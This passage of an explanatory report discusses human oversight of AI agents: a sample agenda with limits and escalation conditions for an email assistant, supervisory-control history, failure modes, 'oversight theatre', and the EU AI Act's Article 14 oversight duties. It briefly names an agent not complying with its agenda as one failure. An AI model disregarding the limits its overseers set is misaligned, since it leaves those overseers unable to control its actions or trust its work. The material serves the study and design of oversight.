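- **Purposes:** keep her correspondence moving, and put her research group before outside requests.
- **Limits on what it may do:** never send unpublished work outside the group.
- **Considerations to weigh:** students depend on her time more than journalists do.
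- **Conditions for escalation:** ask her before declining a second request from the same student.

After the agent acts, the supervisor inspects what it did, looks for patterns and revises the agenda. The first agenda is bound to have gaps, because people often find out what they care about only when they see it neglected.

The proposal draws openly on Sheridan. In his terms, writing the agenda is planning and teaching, and revising it is learning. The supervisor still monitors and intervenes, but the escalation conditions determine when. These conditions have a precedent in SUPERMAN, the MIT arm, which was set up in advance to back off and alert its operator when it hit something.

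The AI agent gets a different kind of instruction. SUPERMAN's operator taught it a procedure and a force limit, which a computer could follow exactly. The agent must weigh a reason such as "Students depend on her time" against other reasons and sometimes set it aside. Sheridan's supervisor also usually planned one task at a time, while the agenda covers a stream of tasks that nobody has listed. The agenda is closer to the guidance a manager gives to staff than to anything Ferrell and Sheridan could give their machine.

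An agent can also fail to follow its agenda in ways that SUPERMAN could not. Baum and colleagues distinguish four failures: the person leaves something out of the agenda, the system does not turn the agenda into a form the agent can use, the agent does not comply, or nobody inspects the results. The person is responsible for the first and usually the last, and the supplier for the other two.

They also argue that the person who sets the agenda must answer for harm within her role even if she was not at fault. This means she must explain and justify what happened, but she is blamed only if she has neither a justification nor an excuse.

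The account is philosophical, and Baum and colleagues have not tested it on users. They concede that an agenda and a schedule of inspections can become "oversight theatre", producing documents that satisfy an auditor but change nothing. The method also takes time and attention, which a busy person may have wanted the agent to save. Some of the interviewed developers had not changed their agents' default settings.

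An escalation rule such as "Ask me about anything unusual" works only if the agent recognises what is unusual, which is the second of Tsamados and colleagues' challenges. A rule based on the number of a student's refused requests will work however poor the agent's judgement is, because a simple program can count them. A supervisor should therefore rely on conditions that ordinary software can check, wherever the task allows it.

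### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act will make human oversight compulsory for the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 is mainly a duty on the supplier, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The organisation that uses the system must then assign a competent person. Under the list in Article 14, much of which Baum and colleagues quote, that person must be able to:

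- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected performance
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

These duties do not apply yet. The EU had planned to introduce the first of them in August 2026, but it changed the timetable in June. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt note in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The earlier date is for uses listed in the Act, such as deciding university admissions. The later one is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

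Many agents will fall outside Article 14 even then, since acting autonomously does not in itself make an agent high-risk. The article usually won't apply to a coding agent or an email assistant, but it will apply to an agent that selects students.

Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's approach to oversight suits agents badly because it assumes human involvement in systems that companies build to work largely without it. Baum and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that an agenda, readable records and escalation conditions can give an overseer the abilities on the list. Both could be right, since a supplier might meet the wording of Article 14 and still give the overseer too much to follow. Knowing about overreliance may not help much either, because Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

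The Act requires oversight to be effective but sets no measure for this. Gaube and colleagues would judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and reaching synergy. Article 14 lists the abilities needed for the first two, but people who have these abilities may not use them. In Anthropic's experiment, about one in seven testers refused the dangerous command, although all of them could have.
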